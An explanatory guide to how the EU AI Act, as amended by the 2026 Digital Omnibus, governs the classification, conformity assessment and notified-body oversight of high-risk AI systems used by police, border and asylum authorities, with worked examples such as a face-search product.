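# Independent testing and conformity assessment of high-risk AI used by police, border and asylum authorities under the EU AI Act

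## What the AI Act requires and who the actors are

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Before a system that the Act classes as high-risk goes on sale or into use, its provider must show that it meets a fixed list of requirements, a process called conformity assessment. The high-risk class includes many of the tools that police forces, border guards and asylum offices use, such as face search, risk scoring and software for assessing evidence.

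Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026 with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the main dates and rewrote several articles. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, merges the two texts and marks the changes. It is unofficial, but it is a quick way to check whether a guide from before the summer of 2026 still has the right wording.

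### The tiers of risk and the security uses

The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, distinguishes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, which form the highest level. High-risk systems, the second level, are lawful if they meet the Act's requirements. The third level carries transparency duties. For instance, the provider of a chatbot must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. Most AI falls into the fourth level, which carries almost no duties.

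The AI Act bans some police uses of AI and classes others as high-risk. Article 5 bans tools that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, while tools that also use other facts are high-risk. Article 5 also bans police from using real-time face recognition in public spaces, except to find certain victims and missing persons, avert an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. Systems used under these exceptions are still high-risk, and each use needs authorisation from a judge or an independent authority, normally in advance.

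A system can be high-risk because it is a safety part of a regulated product (the products are in Annex I) or because of what people use it for (the uses are in Annex III). Security authorities meet the Act mostly through three points of Annex III:

- Point 1, biometrics: remote biometric identification, which means picking out people without their active involvement by comparing their features with a database; sorting people by sensitive attributes inferred from their bodies; and emotion recognition. One-to-one checks that a person is who he claims to be are outside the identification category.
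- Point 6, law enforcement: tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, polygraphs and similar devices, tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence, tools that assess the risk of offending or reoffending, and profiling during an investigation or prosecution.
- Point 7, migration, asylum and borders: polygraphs again, assessments of the security, health or irregular-migration risk that a traveller poses, help with examining asylum, visa and residence applications, and systems that detect or identify people, except for the verification of travel documents.

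All three points on this list apply only where other Union or national law permits the use, so an authority still needs a separate legal basis to use a listed system. Under Article 6(3), a provider may conclude that a listed system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, for example if it performs a narrow procedural task, but this exception does not cover any system that profiles people. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Tax and customs offices running administrative proceedings fall outside the law-enforcement category.

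### The product-safety model

Lawmakers took the method for checking these systems from EU product law, the rules behind the CE mark on toys, lifts and medical devices. Orgalim, the trade association of Europe's technology industries, describes the history of that law in its *FAQs Support document for the NLF*. Legislation once contained detailed technical specifications, so lawmakers had to amend whole acts whenever the technology changed. In the mid-1980s, the "New Approach" kept the essential requirements in law and moved the specifications into harmonised standards. The later New Legislative Framework (NLF) added clearer duties for companies, rules for assessors and stronger market supervision. The *Blue Guide*, first published in 2000, is the standard handbook to these rules.

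The AI Act states aims and leaves the detail to technical standards. Article 15, for instance, demands "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure, and standards are supposed to specify which errors to measure and how. Experts write these standards through the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. CEN-CENELEC's *Call for Evidence on the Revision of the New Legislative Framework* describes this division of labour between law and standards as a public-private partnership. Standards are voluntary, but a provider who follows one cited in the Official Journal is legally presumed to comply on the points it covers. CEN's *The 'New Approach'* explains that, without such a standard, whoever affixes the CE mark bears the burden of proof.

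Depending on the procedure, either the provider's own staff or an outside body then checks the system against the requirements. If the system passes, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for compliance, and affixes the CE mark. Public authorities supervise the system from then on.

Product Compliance Institute's *Public consultation on updating the New Legislative Framework and EU product rules* (2025) describes the CE mark as the manufacturer's own declaration, and reports that consumer organisations worry the public takes it for a certificate of quality. A police buyer can make the same mistake. Buyers should check whether a notified body's identification number follows the mark, as it must when such a body was responsible for the assessment.

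### The actors, in one sale

Suppose a company develops a face-search system and sells it to a national police force. An officer uploads a still from a shop's security camera, and the software compares the face with a database of custody photographs and returns a list of likely matches. This is remote biometric identification, but the ban on real-time use in Article 5 does not apply because the search runs on recorded images some time after the event.

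The company is the provider and must do most of the work. It must meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, run a quality management system (documented procedures for design, testing, data and changes), take the AI system through conformity assessment, sign the EU declaration of conformity and monitor the AI system's performance after the sale. If the company is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative in the EU.

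The police force is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. It must follow the instructions for use, assign trained people to oversee the searches, and keep the logs it controls, generally for at least six months. Before first use, it must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. A force becomes the provider if it has a system built and puts it into service under its own name, substantially modifies a system it bought, or starts using an ordinary photo-sorting program to identify suspects.

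A notified body is an outside organisation officially designated to assess systems and issue certificates. It examines the company's quality management system and technical file, may demand more tests or run its own, and must refuse the certificate if the system does not meet the requirements. The notifying authority assesses applicants for this role, notifies the Commission and the other member states of those it accepts (hence the name), and monitors them afterwards. A member state may leave the assessing and monitoring to its national accreditation body, which attests that testers and certifiers are competent for a given task. An applicant that already holds an accreditation certificate attaches it to the application.

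The market surveillance authority oversees systems already on the market or in use. It can obtain the company's documentation and data sets and order corrections. For police, border and asylum systems, Article 74(8) gives this role to the data protection authority or another body set up under the same conditions. For EU agencies, the European Data Protection Supervisor fills it. In the example, if the face-search system goes to outside assessment, the market surveillance authority also acts as the notified body, because the customer is a police force.

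### What the company has to prove

Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements that a conformity assessment measures a system against. For the face-search company they come to this:

- Article 9, risk management. The company must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and repeat the exercise throughout the system's life. It must test before release, against metrics and thresholds it has fixed in advance.
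- Article 10, data. Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people the force will search for and, as far as possible, free of errors. The company must look for bias and correct it. Where no other data will do, a new Article 4a allows it to process sensitive data such as ethnicity for that purpose, under strict safeguards.
- Article 11, technical documentation. A file must describe the system, its development, its tests and its limits in enough detail for an assessor to judge compliance. The file includes test reports that the responsible staff have dated and signed.
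- Article 12, logs. The system must record events automatically. For remote biometric identification the minimum is the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.
- Article 13, information for the deployer. The instructions must give the force the level of accuracy to expect, the conditions that may affect it and, where appropriate, the performance for particular groups of people.
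- Article 14, human oversight. The people in charge must be able to understand the output, resist the tendency to over-rely on it, override it and stop the system. Before the force acts on an identification, two competent people must each confirm it, but Union or national law may waive this for police, migration, border and asylum uses if it considers the rule disproportionate.
- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Performance must be appropriate and consistent over the system's life, and the system must resist attacks such as tampering with its training data.

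Almost none of these duties includes a numerical threshold. Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks to a level they can judge "acceptable", but gives no scale for that judgement. Two honest providers could set different limits on false matches and both claim to comply. Product law normally relies on standards to fill such gaps, but this means the result depends heavily on the standards and on the person judging.

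Article 9(3) also limits the provider's duty to risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce, so a system with a flawless technical file can still be used harmfully. For example, police policy largely determines whose photographs go in the database, so the risks of that choice fall mainly to the force's own impact assessment.

### Why trust is at stake

Nearly all the information these rules generate goes to the police force and the authorities. The force is also the customer, and the person whose face the system searches for has no part in the sale. In most product markets, sellers have a commercial reason to listen to disappointed customers, who can complain or buy elsewhere. A person arrested after a false match cannot switch to another supplier. Article 7 of the Act treats this kind of dependence as a risk factor in its own right. When the Commission considers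 adding uses to Annex III, it must weigh whether people can realistically opt out of the result and how much power the deployer holds over them.

The legislators explain why they classed police tools as high-risk in *Recital 59* (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. They cite the imbalance of power between police and citizens, and consequences that include surveillance, arrest and loss of liberty. They warn that a poorly trained or tested system may single people out unjustly. They add that suspects have difficulty getting meaningful information about such systems, and therefore difficulty challenging the results in court.

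People identified by these systems often do not know the systems exist. Remote identification does not require their cooperation, and the systems are registered in a non-public section of the EU database that only the Commission and the supervising authorities can access. Courts and data protection authorities can still help someone who learns of a search. For everyone else, protection depends on whether someone competent and independent examined the system before the police began using it.

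### When the duties apply

The Act takes effect in stages. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) dates the entry into force of the Omnibus to 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties for Annex III systems would have begun. The timetable is now this:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on notifying authorities and notified bodies |
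| 2 August 2026 | General date of application |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems, including the security uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (Annex I) |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | Final date for AI components of the EU's large-scale IT systems (Annex X) placed on the market or put into service before 2 August 2027 |

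The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) give two reasons for the postponement: standards and other guidance were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. Both problems remain. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

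The natural reading of the postponement is that conformity assessment also waits for the later dates, even though the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and the article on conformity assessment is in Section 5. This is because Section 1 contains the rule that makes a system high-risk, and Section 3 contains the provider's duty to have it assessed.

Older systems get more time to comply. The European Parliament and Council explain in recital 39 that this extra time applies to a type and model rather than to each copy. If the company lawfully sells one copy of its face-search system before 2 December 2027, it may keep selling the same design to other forces after that date without a conformity assessment. It must meet the full duties once it changes the design significantly, or by 2 August 2030 at the latest because its customers are public authorities. A force that buys in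 2028 may therefore receive a system that nobody has assessed under the Act, and it would do well to ask when the first copy was sold.

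## Which assessment procedure applies to a security system

A provider finds the right procedure by checking, in this order, whether Article 2(3) excludes the use, whether Article 5 bans it, whether Annex III lists it, whether the exemption in Article 6(3) applies, and which procedure Article 43 assigns. For most police, border and asylum tools, that procedure is internal control, which means the provider assesses its own system and no outsider has to test it before officers start using it.

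### Uses outside the Act

The exclusion in Article 2(3) applies to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of organisation uses it. *Automating Authority* (Jones and Lanneau, 2025), a study for the civil liberties group Statewatch, points out that police forces as well as intelligence services can therefore rely on the exclusion.

The Act's national security exemption covers only AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a police force buys a face-search system for counter-espionage and its detectives then use it to investigate burglaries, the Act applies to the burglary searches. A company that sells the same product to an intelligence service and a police force needs a conformity assessment for the police sale.

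EU institutions and national governments have long disagreed about how far EU law reaches into national security. Jones and Lanneau cite the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, who argues that the national security exclusion in Article 2(3) conflicts with the case law of the EU Court of Justice, so judges will probably have to settle its limits. Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, object that the exclusion risks leaving people very weakly protected in one of the most intrusive fields for AI. A practical weakness is that Article 2(3) requires no paperwork, so an assessor who meets a claim of national security should ask for the system's purpose in writing and check which units can log in.

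Article 2(4) creates another gap by exempting foreign authorities and international organisations that use AI in law-enforcement cooperation with the EU, provided they offer adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. Jones and Lanneau fear that European police could send data to INSIGHT, an analysis platform that Interpol is developing, and use the results even though nobody has assessed the platform under the Act. The exemption clearly covers Interpol, but it is less clear whether a European force that acts on the results has duties of its own.

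### Banned uses

A conformity assessment cannot make a banned practice lawful, so the check for banned practices comes before any work on the technical file. Article 5 bans both the sale and the use of systems that predict crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, whereas it bans police from using real-time face recognition in public spaces but does not ban its sale. A company may therefore sell a real-time face-recognition system with a valid declaration of conformity to a police force that is not allowed to use it.

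A police force may use real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces only if its member state has passed a law allowing it, and only for the purposes listed in Article 5. The force must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system. In an urgent case, it may start before a judge or independent authority has given permission, but it must request permission within 24 hours. If permission is refused, the force must stop immediately and delete the data and results.

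The ban on crime prediction does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Jones and Lanneau read this to mean that police may use such a tool on someone they have already singled out, but not to pick out suspects from a large data set. That reading fits the text, although some providers will be tempted to exploit the word "solely" by adding a token fact to a profile. An assessor of a re-offending score should start by checking which inputs it uses and how much weight each has.

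This ban covers only criminal offences. It does not cover a tool that predicts whether a visa applicant will overstay, even if the tool works from a profile alone. Article 5 also bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, but not in police interviews or at borders. Jones and Lanneau report that the European Data Protection Supervisor objected to this limit, arguing that the ban at work exists because of the imbalance of power, and that this reason applies even more to policing and border control.

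### Annex III and the exemption for minor tasks

A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines by the provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales material. If a brochure presents a product as a way to find likely reoffenders, that counts towards its intended purpose even if the manual describes it as general data analysis.

The European Commission was due to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, but it issued a draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), on 19 May. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Secure Privacy also notes that the guidelines are not law, but that supervisors will start from them. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement does not affect classification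 in the draft. A re-offending score is high-risk even if a probation officer makes every decision, because the officer's presence does not change the tool's purpose.

A system can pose no significant risk, and so qualify for the exemption in Article 6(3), because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. It must also meet one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting asylum files by language.
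- It improves the result of finished human work, such as the wording of a report that an officer has already written.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as translating documents before a visa interview.

A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption, even if it meets one of these conditions. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as behaviour, reliability or movements. The rule makes sense because the exemption is for systems that barely affect the outcome, and a score for a person tends to affect how an official treats that person well before any formal decision. Without the rule, the vendor of a visa-risk tool could argue that its score merely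 prepares the consular officer's decision.

The exemption remains available mainly to tools that work on files, images or recordings. A program that checks whether someone has edited a photograph may evaluate the reliability of evidence, a use listed in Annex III, but it does not profile anyone. The consultancy Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* adds that the exemption is unavailable to complex configurations that materially influence high-risk decisions. That would presumably rule out the exemption for a scoring system that a vendor has split into harmless-looking modules.

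The provider makes this judgement without anyone's approval, but must document its reasons before the sale and register the system. Smuha and Yeung trace the exemption to the Council's 2022 negotiating position and argue that it undermines the legal certainty a fixed list should provide. The profiling rule reduces this problem for security tools because it covers most of the scores in points 6 and 7.

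### Internal control or outside assessment

Article 43(2) requires the internal control procedure for every system in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include law enforcement (point 6) and migration, asylum and borders (point 7). The provider of a re-offending score or a visa-risk tool therefore checks its own procedures and technical file, and the Act provides no alternative.

Only the biometric systems in point 1 can require outside assessment, under Annex VII. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, map the rules for systems outside policing and migration, and the same test applies to security authorities. A provider may choose between internal control and Annex VII if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or the common specifications that the Commission can adopt in their place.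 It must use Annex VII in any of these situations:

- No harmonised standards exist and no common specifications are available.
- The provider has applied the standard only in part or not at all.
- Common specifications exist but the provider has not applied them.
- The Commission has published the standard's reference with a restriction. In that case only the restricted part needs outside assessment.

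Smuha and Yeung write that providers of biometric identification systems must go to a notified body, but this is true only while one of these situations applies.

At present every provider of a point 1 system is in that position, because the necessary standards are missing. The one published standard covers quality management, and it cannot by itself allow a provider to use internal control. This is because Article 43(1) refers to the requirements in Section 2 of the chapter on high-risk systems, such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight, while quality management is a duty under Article 17, in Section 3.

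Compulsory outside assessment is therefore largely temporary and will be required less often as the standards bodies finish their work. The Commission could shorten this period by adopting common specifications. Article 41 allows this, for example, if the standards bodies miss their deadline and no standard is likely within a reasonable time. The same face-search product could need an outside assessor in December 2027 but not two years later, even if its error rates had not changed.

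Some products fit two points of Annex III. A border lie detector that reads facial expressions is both an emotion recognition system (point 1) and a tool similar to a polygraph (point 7). Article 43 has no rule for this overlap. The stricter procedure should probably prevail, because Article 43(1) contains a special provision for biometric systems that immigration and asylum authorities will use. That provision would have little purpose if point 7 placed all those systems under internal control.

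The Omnibus added a rule for overlaps with product law, shown in Osborne Clarke's merged text. If a system falls under both Annex III and a product law listed in Section A of Annex I, its provider follows the procedure in the product law. The listed laws include the directive on radio equipment, so the maker of a handheld face scanner with a wireless connection should take legal advice before assuming that Article 43(1) applies.

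### Six cases

The table applies the whole sequence to six systems.

| System | Excluded or banned? | Annex III | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live face recognition for police in public spaces | Use banned outside the exceptions in Article 5 | Point 1 | Annex VII, with a public authority as notified body; internal control possible if the provider fully applies standards or common specifications |
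| The same product for a stadium operator | Neither, if the operator acts for itself | Point 1 | Same rule, but the provider chooses its notified body |
| Re-offending score | Banned if based solely on profiling or personality traits | Point 6 | Internal control |
| Visa-risk tool | Neither, unless it predicts crime from a profile alone | Point 7 | Internal control |
| One-to-one passport gate | Neither | Probably not listed | None under the Act |
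| Intelligence-service tool | Excluded if used exclusively for national security | Irrelevant | None under the Act |

The ban on live face recognition does not apply to the stadium operator because it concerns law enforcement, though data protection law may still forbid the system. The Act also counts work on behalf of the police as law enforcement, so the ban would apply if officers asked the operator to look for suspects in the crowd.

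The passport gate compares a traveller's face with the passport photograph, so the exceptions for one-to-one checks in point 1 and for travel documents in point 7 probably cover it. Some doubt remains about point 7 because it also covers "recognising" people, and a face match checks the traveller as well as the document. Even if point 7 applied, the procedure would be internal control. A gate that also searches a watch list identifies people, so its provider must go through the whole sequence again.

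The legislators reserved outside assessment for biometrics and did not extend it to other tools with equally serious consequences. For now, a biometric system used at a stadium needs an outside assessor, even though a false match may only embarrass a visitor and spoil their evening. A tool that scores the risk of re-offending needs no outside assessor, and a wrong score may influence whether someone goes to prison.

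### Urgent use before assessment

Article 46 allows a market surveillance authority to authorise a specific high-risk system in its own country before the provider has completed the conformity assessment. It may do so only for exceptional reasons of public security or to protect life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. The authorisation is temporary, and the assessment must continue without undue delay.

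The authority may agree only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements, so Article 46 relaxes the procedure but not the requirements. It is hard to see how an authority could reach that conclusion quickly and confidently before the assessment is complete.

In an urgent case involving exceptional reasons of public security, or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, law-enforcement and civil protection authorities may start using a system before they have authorisation. They must request it during or after the use "without undue delay", but there is no fixed deadline like the 24 hours for live face recognition. If the market surveillance authority refuses, they must stop using the system immediately and discard all results, though this does not undo any arrest those results have already led to.

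The market surveillance authority informs the Commission and the other member states of each authorisation, though it need not share sensitive operational data. If none of them objects within 15 days, an ordinary authorisation counts as justified. If any of them objects, the Commission consults the authority's member state and decides whether the authorisation is justified. If the Commission finds that it is not, the authority must withdraw it.

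Article 46(2) opens the urgent route only to law-enforcement and civil protection authorities, so an ordinary visa office cannot use it, while a border guard with policing powers probably can. Jones and Lanneau, however, describe the route as open to migration authorities too. They add that an authority relying on Article 46 need not send its fundamental rights impact assessment to the supervisor.

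They also doubt that any existing AI system could deal with such an emergency. That doubt seems too strong, since a force searching for a kidnapped child might well want a new face-search product the same evening. But Article 46 does not lift the bans in Article 5, so a live search would still have to meet the conditions there.

### Systems already in use

Article 111(2) sets a deadline of 2 August 2030 for older high-risk systems to comply, but only if they are intended for public authorities. Private users have no deadline, so a stadium operator could run a face-recognition system from 2027 indefinitely if nobody changes its design significantly. A police force using the same product would have until August 2030 to comply. The bans in Article 5 apply to older systems too.

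When Jones and Lanneau criticised this arrangement in 2025, the cut-off was 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved it to 2 December 2027 but did not change the 2030 date, so providers have sixteen more months to put unassessed designs on the market.

Article 111(1) sets a separate deadline of 31 December 2030 for older AI components of the EU's large border and police databases. These databases include the Schengen Information System, the Visa Information System, the asylum fingerprint database Eurodac, the Entry/Exit System, the travel authorisation system ETIAS, the database of non-EU nationals' criminal records, and the shared components that link them. Unlike under the general rule, a significant design change does not bring this deadline forward. In the meantime, evaluations of each database must take the Act's requirements into account.

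Jones and Lanneau regard the profiling planned for ETIAS and the Visa Information System as perhaps the most invasive use announced so far. Algorithms will help decide whether a traveller poses a security, irregular-migration or epidemic risk. A newly designed risk tool that a national visa office buys in 2028 will need a conformity assessment before use, but a similar tool built into the Visa Information System by July 2027 will not need one until the end of 2030.

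The Omnibus left the cut-off for the databases at 2 August 2027, four months before the high-risk duties begin. A component that goes live in October 2027 seems to fall under the general rule for public authorities, which would give it an earlier deadline than components that went live before the cut-off.

### The dispute over self-assessment

The legislators defend self-assessment in recital 125 of the 2024 Act. They argue that professional certifiers are experienced in product safety, while systems such as scoring tools pose different kinds of risk, so outside assessment should be limited at first, except for biometrics. Under Article 43(6), the Commission may move systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III to outside assessment, taking into account how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

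According to Smuha and Yeung, this model rests on a more general idea that firms understand their own systems best and are best placed to prevent harm. The European Parliament and Council left Article 43(2) unchanged when they amended the Act in 2026. In the amendment's recitals, they describe the compliance burden as heavier than expected, which suggests little interest in more outside assessment.

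Smuha and Yeung argue that the provider, which decides which remaining risks are "acceptable", may judge them very differently from the people who bear them, such as a wrongly flagged traveller. Supervisors generally intervene only once they have grounds to suspect a breach, whereas medicines regulators review drugs before they go on sale.

A comparison of toy recalls by Derek Larson and Sara Jordan offers only loose support for independent testing. Over two years, recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where toy makers assess their own products, than in the United States, which requires independent testing. But recall numbers also depend on how hard the authorities look for faults. Bias in a risk score is also harder to find than a choking hazard in a toy, which arguably makes self-assessment riskier for AI, since faults the provider misses may stay hidden for longer.

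Jones and Lanneau criticise the security exemptions. A document they obtained credits lobbying by the European Clearing Board, an informal group that senior police officers set up, with "important changes" to the Council's position, including on classification and remote biometrics. Jones and Lanneau openly oppose AI in policing and border control, but part of their complaint is not specific to the police, because internal control also applies to software that grades exams or filters job applications.

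The Act gives security systems special treatment through the national security exclusion, the provision for urgent use, the extra time for EU databases and the non-public register. For example, a risk tool in the Visa Information System may need no assessment until the end of 2030. Its provider can then do the assessment itself, and applicants cannot look up the tool in the register. Jones and Lanneau note that applicants outside the EU also have none of the rights that the Act gives to affected people.

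Recital 125 justifies self-assessment for an initial phase, so its argument should weaken as assessors gain experience with AI. The Commission can then extend outside assessment to more systems under Article 43(6) without a new law. Until it does, a police force that wants an independent test of a re-offending score has to require one in the purchase contract.

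## Who may carry out the assessment

When a biometric system needs an outside assessment, who carries it out depends on the customer. A vendor selling to a stadium operator may hire any notified body designated for that type of system, but a public authority assesses systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities. For EU agencies such as Europol (policing) and Frontex (borders), that authority is the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). The Act describes competence in detail only for commercial bodies, so those rules are still the best guide to what any assessor of these systems should know.

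### The commercial notified body

A company that wants to become a notified body applies to the notifying authority of the member state where it has its seat, describing the activities, procedure and types of AI system for which it claims competence. Accreditation is optional, since Springlex's *Article 29 Application of a conformity assessment body for notification* requires a certificate only "where one exists". Once the notifying authority has announced the new body, the Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object if the body is accredited and two months if it is not.

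Article 31 sets the conditions a body must meet. The Commission's page, AI Act Service Desk's *Article 31*, follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. The body must have legal personality, suitable processes and cybersecurity, and liability insurance unless the state carries the liability. It must also be independent of the companies it assesses. The most demanding condition, in paragraph 11, is that the body must always have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant types of AI system, data and computing, and the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. For the face-search system, it would need staff who can tell whether the test photographs resemble the stills that officers will upload, and staff who can judge whether the oversight arrangements would work in a police station. The Act sets no minimum number of staff, so the notifying authority decides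 what is enough.

A notified body may subcontract specific tasks, such as having a laboratory measure error rates. Article 33 requires it to get the provider's agreement, check that the subcontractor meets the requirements of Article 31, and inform the notifying authority. The notified body remains fully responsible for the work and must keep its records on the subcontractor for five years after the arrangement ends. Article 31(11) also requires it to have enough expertise of its own to evaluate the work outsiders do for it, so a firm that only forwards a laboratory's report does not qualify.

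According to JD Supra's *Standardization for Compliance in the European Union's AI Act*, after issuing a certificate, the body can suspend, restrict or withdraw it if the system no longer meets the requirements, unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline the body sets. Providers should be able to appeal. *Article 39* allows bodies from outside the EU to carry out assessments if their country has an agreement with the Union and they meet the requirements of Article 31 or an equivalent level of compliance.

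The Omnibus made it easier for bodies that already certify products such as medical devices and radio equipment under the laws in Section A of Annex I to qualify under the AI Act. They can submit a single application under the product law and the AI Act if the product law provides for one. They may also assess high-risk AI in those products before they are designated under the AI Act, provided that an authority has already checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation by late January 2028. This exception does not cover stand-alone face-search software, which is high-risk because of Annex III.

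### Accreditation and the choice of standard

National accreditation bodies judge assessors against published standards. Three of these matter most for AI systems, and they cover different skills:

- ISO/IEC 17021-1 is for bodies that audit management systems. Such an auditor would check whether the face-search company has a procedure for testing its software on different groups of people, and whether its staff follow it.
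- ISO/IEC 17025 is for testing and calibration laboratories. A laboratory would run the searches and measure how often the software returns the wrong person.
- ISO/IEC 17065 is for bodies that certify products, processes and services. A certifier would weigh the audit, the measurements and the technical file, and decide whether this particular system meets the requirements.

The Act leaves the choice of accreditation standard open. In EU product law, accreditors in different countries used to apply different standards to the same task, which made results hard to compare and left some assessors with higher costs than their competitors. European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), the association of national accreditation bodies, therefore asked experts to pick one preferred standard for each procedure. In the May 2026 edition of its list, EA (2026) names ISO/IEC 17065 for the Annex VII procedure.

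EA prefers ISO/IEC 17065 for Annex VII because the assessor examines the technical documentation as well as the quality management system, and EA counts examining the documentation as product certification. It treats Annex VII as equivalent to module H1, one of the standard building blocks, lettered A to H, from which EU product laws assemble their assessment procedures. Module H1 combines an audit of the manufacturer's quality system with an examination of the design. For module H, which includes only the audit, EA prefers ISO/IEC 17021-1, with the extra condition that auditors know the product.

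The choice of ISO/IEC 17065 seems right for face search. A company can follow an excellent testing procedure and still produce software that mistakes too many people for someone else, and an assessor trained only to audit procedures might miss this. The standard also covers the other skills. When some accreditors objected that it does not cover testing, EA replied that clause 6.2 requires tests to meet the relevant parts of ISO/IEC 17025. EA adds that its members still need to agree which clauses of ISO/IEC 17021-1 apply when a product certifier audits a quality system.

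Sources differ on how binding this preference is. EA says its preferred standards have been mandatory since April 2023, unless a notifying authority has published a different choice. Jacobs and colleagues write that the standards are not legally binding, and that neither the EU nor any member state has fixed a standard for Annex VII. Both can be true if EA's rule binds its member accreditation bodies while governments remain free to choose. A company seeking accreditation for Annex VII should prepare for ISO/IEC 17065 and check whether its notifying authority has published a different choice.

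An accredited body also benefits from the legal presumption in Article 32, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 32 Presumption of conformity with requirements relating to notified bodies*. A body that meets a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is presumed to meet Article 31, but only on the points the standard covers. ISO/IEC 17065 is a general standard that EA also prefers for toys and hot-water boilers. Meeting it does not by itself show that anyone on the staff understands face recognition, so the accreditor has to check the AI expertise in Article 31(11) separately.

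European co-operation for Accreditation (EA) revised its mandatory document on accreditation for notified bodies in June 2026 and added a chapter on subcontracting. All national accreditation bodies must apply the new requirements by 25 June 2027, according to *Notified bodies* (2026) by Accredia, Italy's accreditation body. That is about five months before the high-risk duties for Annex III systems begin.

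### The codes that define a body's scope

A designation covers only the types of system that the notifying authority lists in it. The Omnibus added Annex XIV, a list of codes for specifying these types, which applicants must use in their applications. Codes that begin with AIP refer to AI in regulated products, AIB codes to the biometric uses in point 1 of Annex III, and AIH codes to the underlying technology.

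To assess the face-search system, a body needs the codes AIB 0201 (remote biometric identification) and AIH 0204 (machine learning that processes images and video). A body with AIB 0201 and AIH 0202 (signals and audio) could assess software that identifies people by voice, but not software that identifies them by face. If the company added a generative model that let officers search by typing a description, the assessor would probably also need AIH 0301. For a system that recognises emotions from facial expressions, the assessor needs AIB 0203 instead of AIB 0201.

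The European Parliament and Council explain in recital 43 that the combination of codes should ensure that a body is fully competent for the systems it assesses. But the codes may be too few and too broad to ensure this. AIH 0204 covers systems ranging from tumour scans to surveillance video, and AIB 0201 covers both a live camera at a railway station and a search of old photographs. A buyer should therefore treat the codes as a first filter and ask what systems the body's staff have tested.

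The accreditation certificate should match these codes, because EA wants accreditation scopes to follow the structure of the Commission's database of notified bodies (EA, 2026). Its sample scopes list the product, procedure and relevant annex for laws on subjects from pressure equipment to cybersecurity, but none covers the AI Act. By analogy, the entry for the running example would list remote biometric identification from images and video as the product, assessment of the quality management system and technical documentation as the procedure, and Annex VII as the relevant annex.

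Annex XIV has no codes for the law-enforcement and migration tools in points 6 and 7 of Annex III, because those tools go through internal control. If the Commission requires outside assessment of re-offending scores, it will also have to add a code for them, which it can do by delegated act under Article 30(2).

### Public authorities as notified bodies

When the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, the market surveillance authority under Article 74(8), such as the data protection authority, acts as the notified body. In *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, a speech to members of the European Parliament, EDPS head Wiewiórowski (2026) recalls that many early commentators saw his office's role as a model for the member states. The member states made different choices, so a vendor has to look up the right authority in each.

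The authority receives the role directly from Article 43(1), without applying for it or first being examined by a notifying authority. It should have the same powers as a commercial body under Annex VII, including the power to refuse a certificate. It is less clear whether it must meet every condition in Article 31, because the notifying authority normally checks those conditions during designation, which does not happen here. An authority that wants police forces and the public to trust its certificates would still do well to publish how it meets Article 31(11).

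A data protection authority knows the law on police databases and is used to handling confidential files. Measuring the error rate of face-recognition software takes different skills, which the authority will often have to buy in. If it is bound by Article 33 like any other notified body, it may subcontract the measurements to a laboratory with the provider's agreement, but it needs someone on its own staff who can find the weaknesses in the laboratory's report.

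Article 43(1) leaves several practical questions open:

- It does not name border authorities. A border guard with policing powers counts as law enforcement, and one that decides who may enter the country is probably an immigration authority, so this gap should rarely matter.
- It does not settle which country's authority assesses a product that police forces in several member states will use. One assessment should be enough, since certificates in EU product law normally hold across the Union, but the company should ask the authorities concerned to confirm this.
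- It makes no provision for a product with both private and police customers. A commercial body's certificate is good for the stadium but not for the police force. The company should plan for two assessments unless the authority agrees to reuse some of the commercial body's work.

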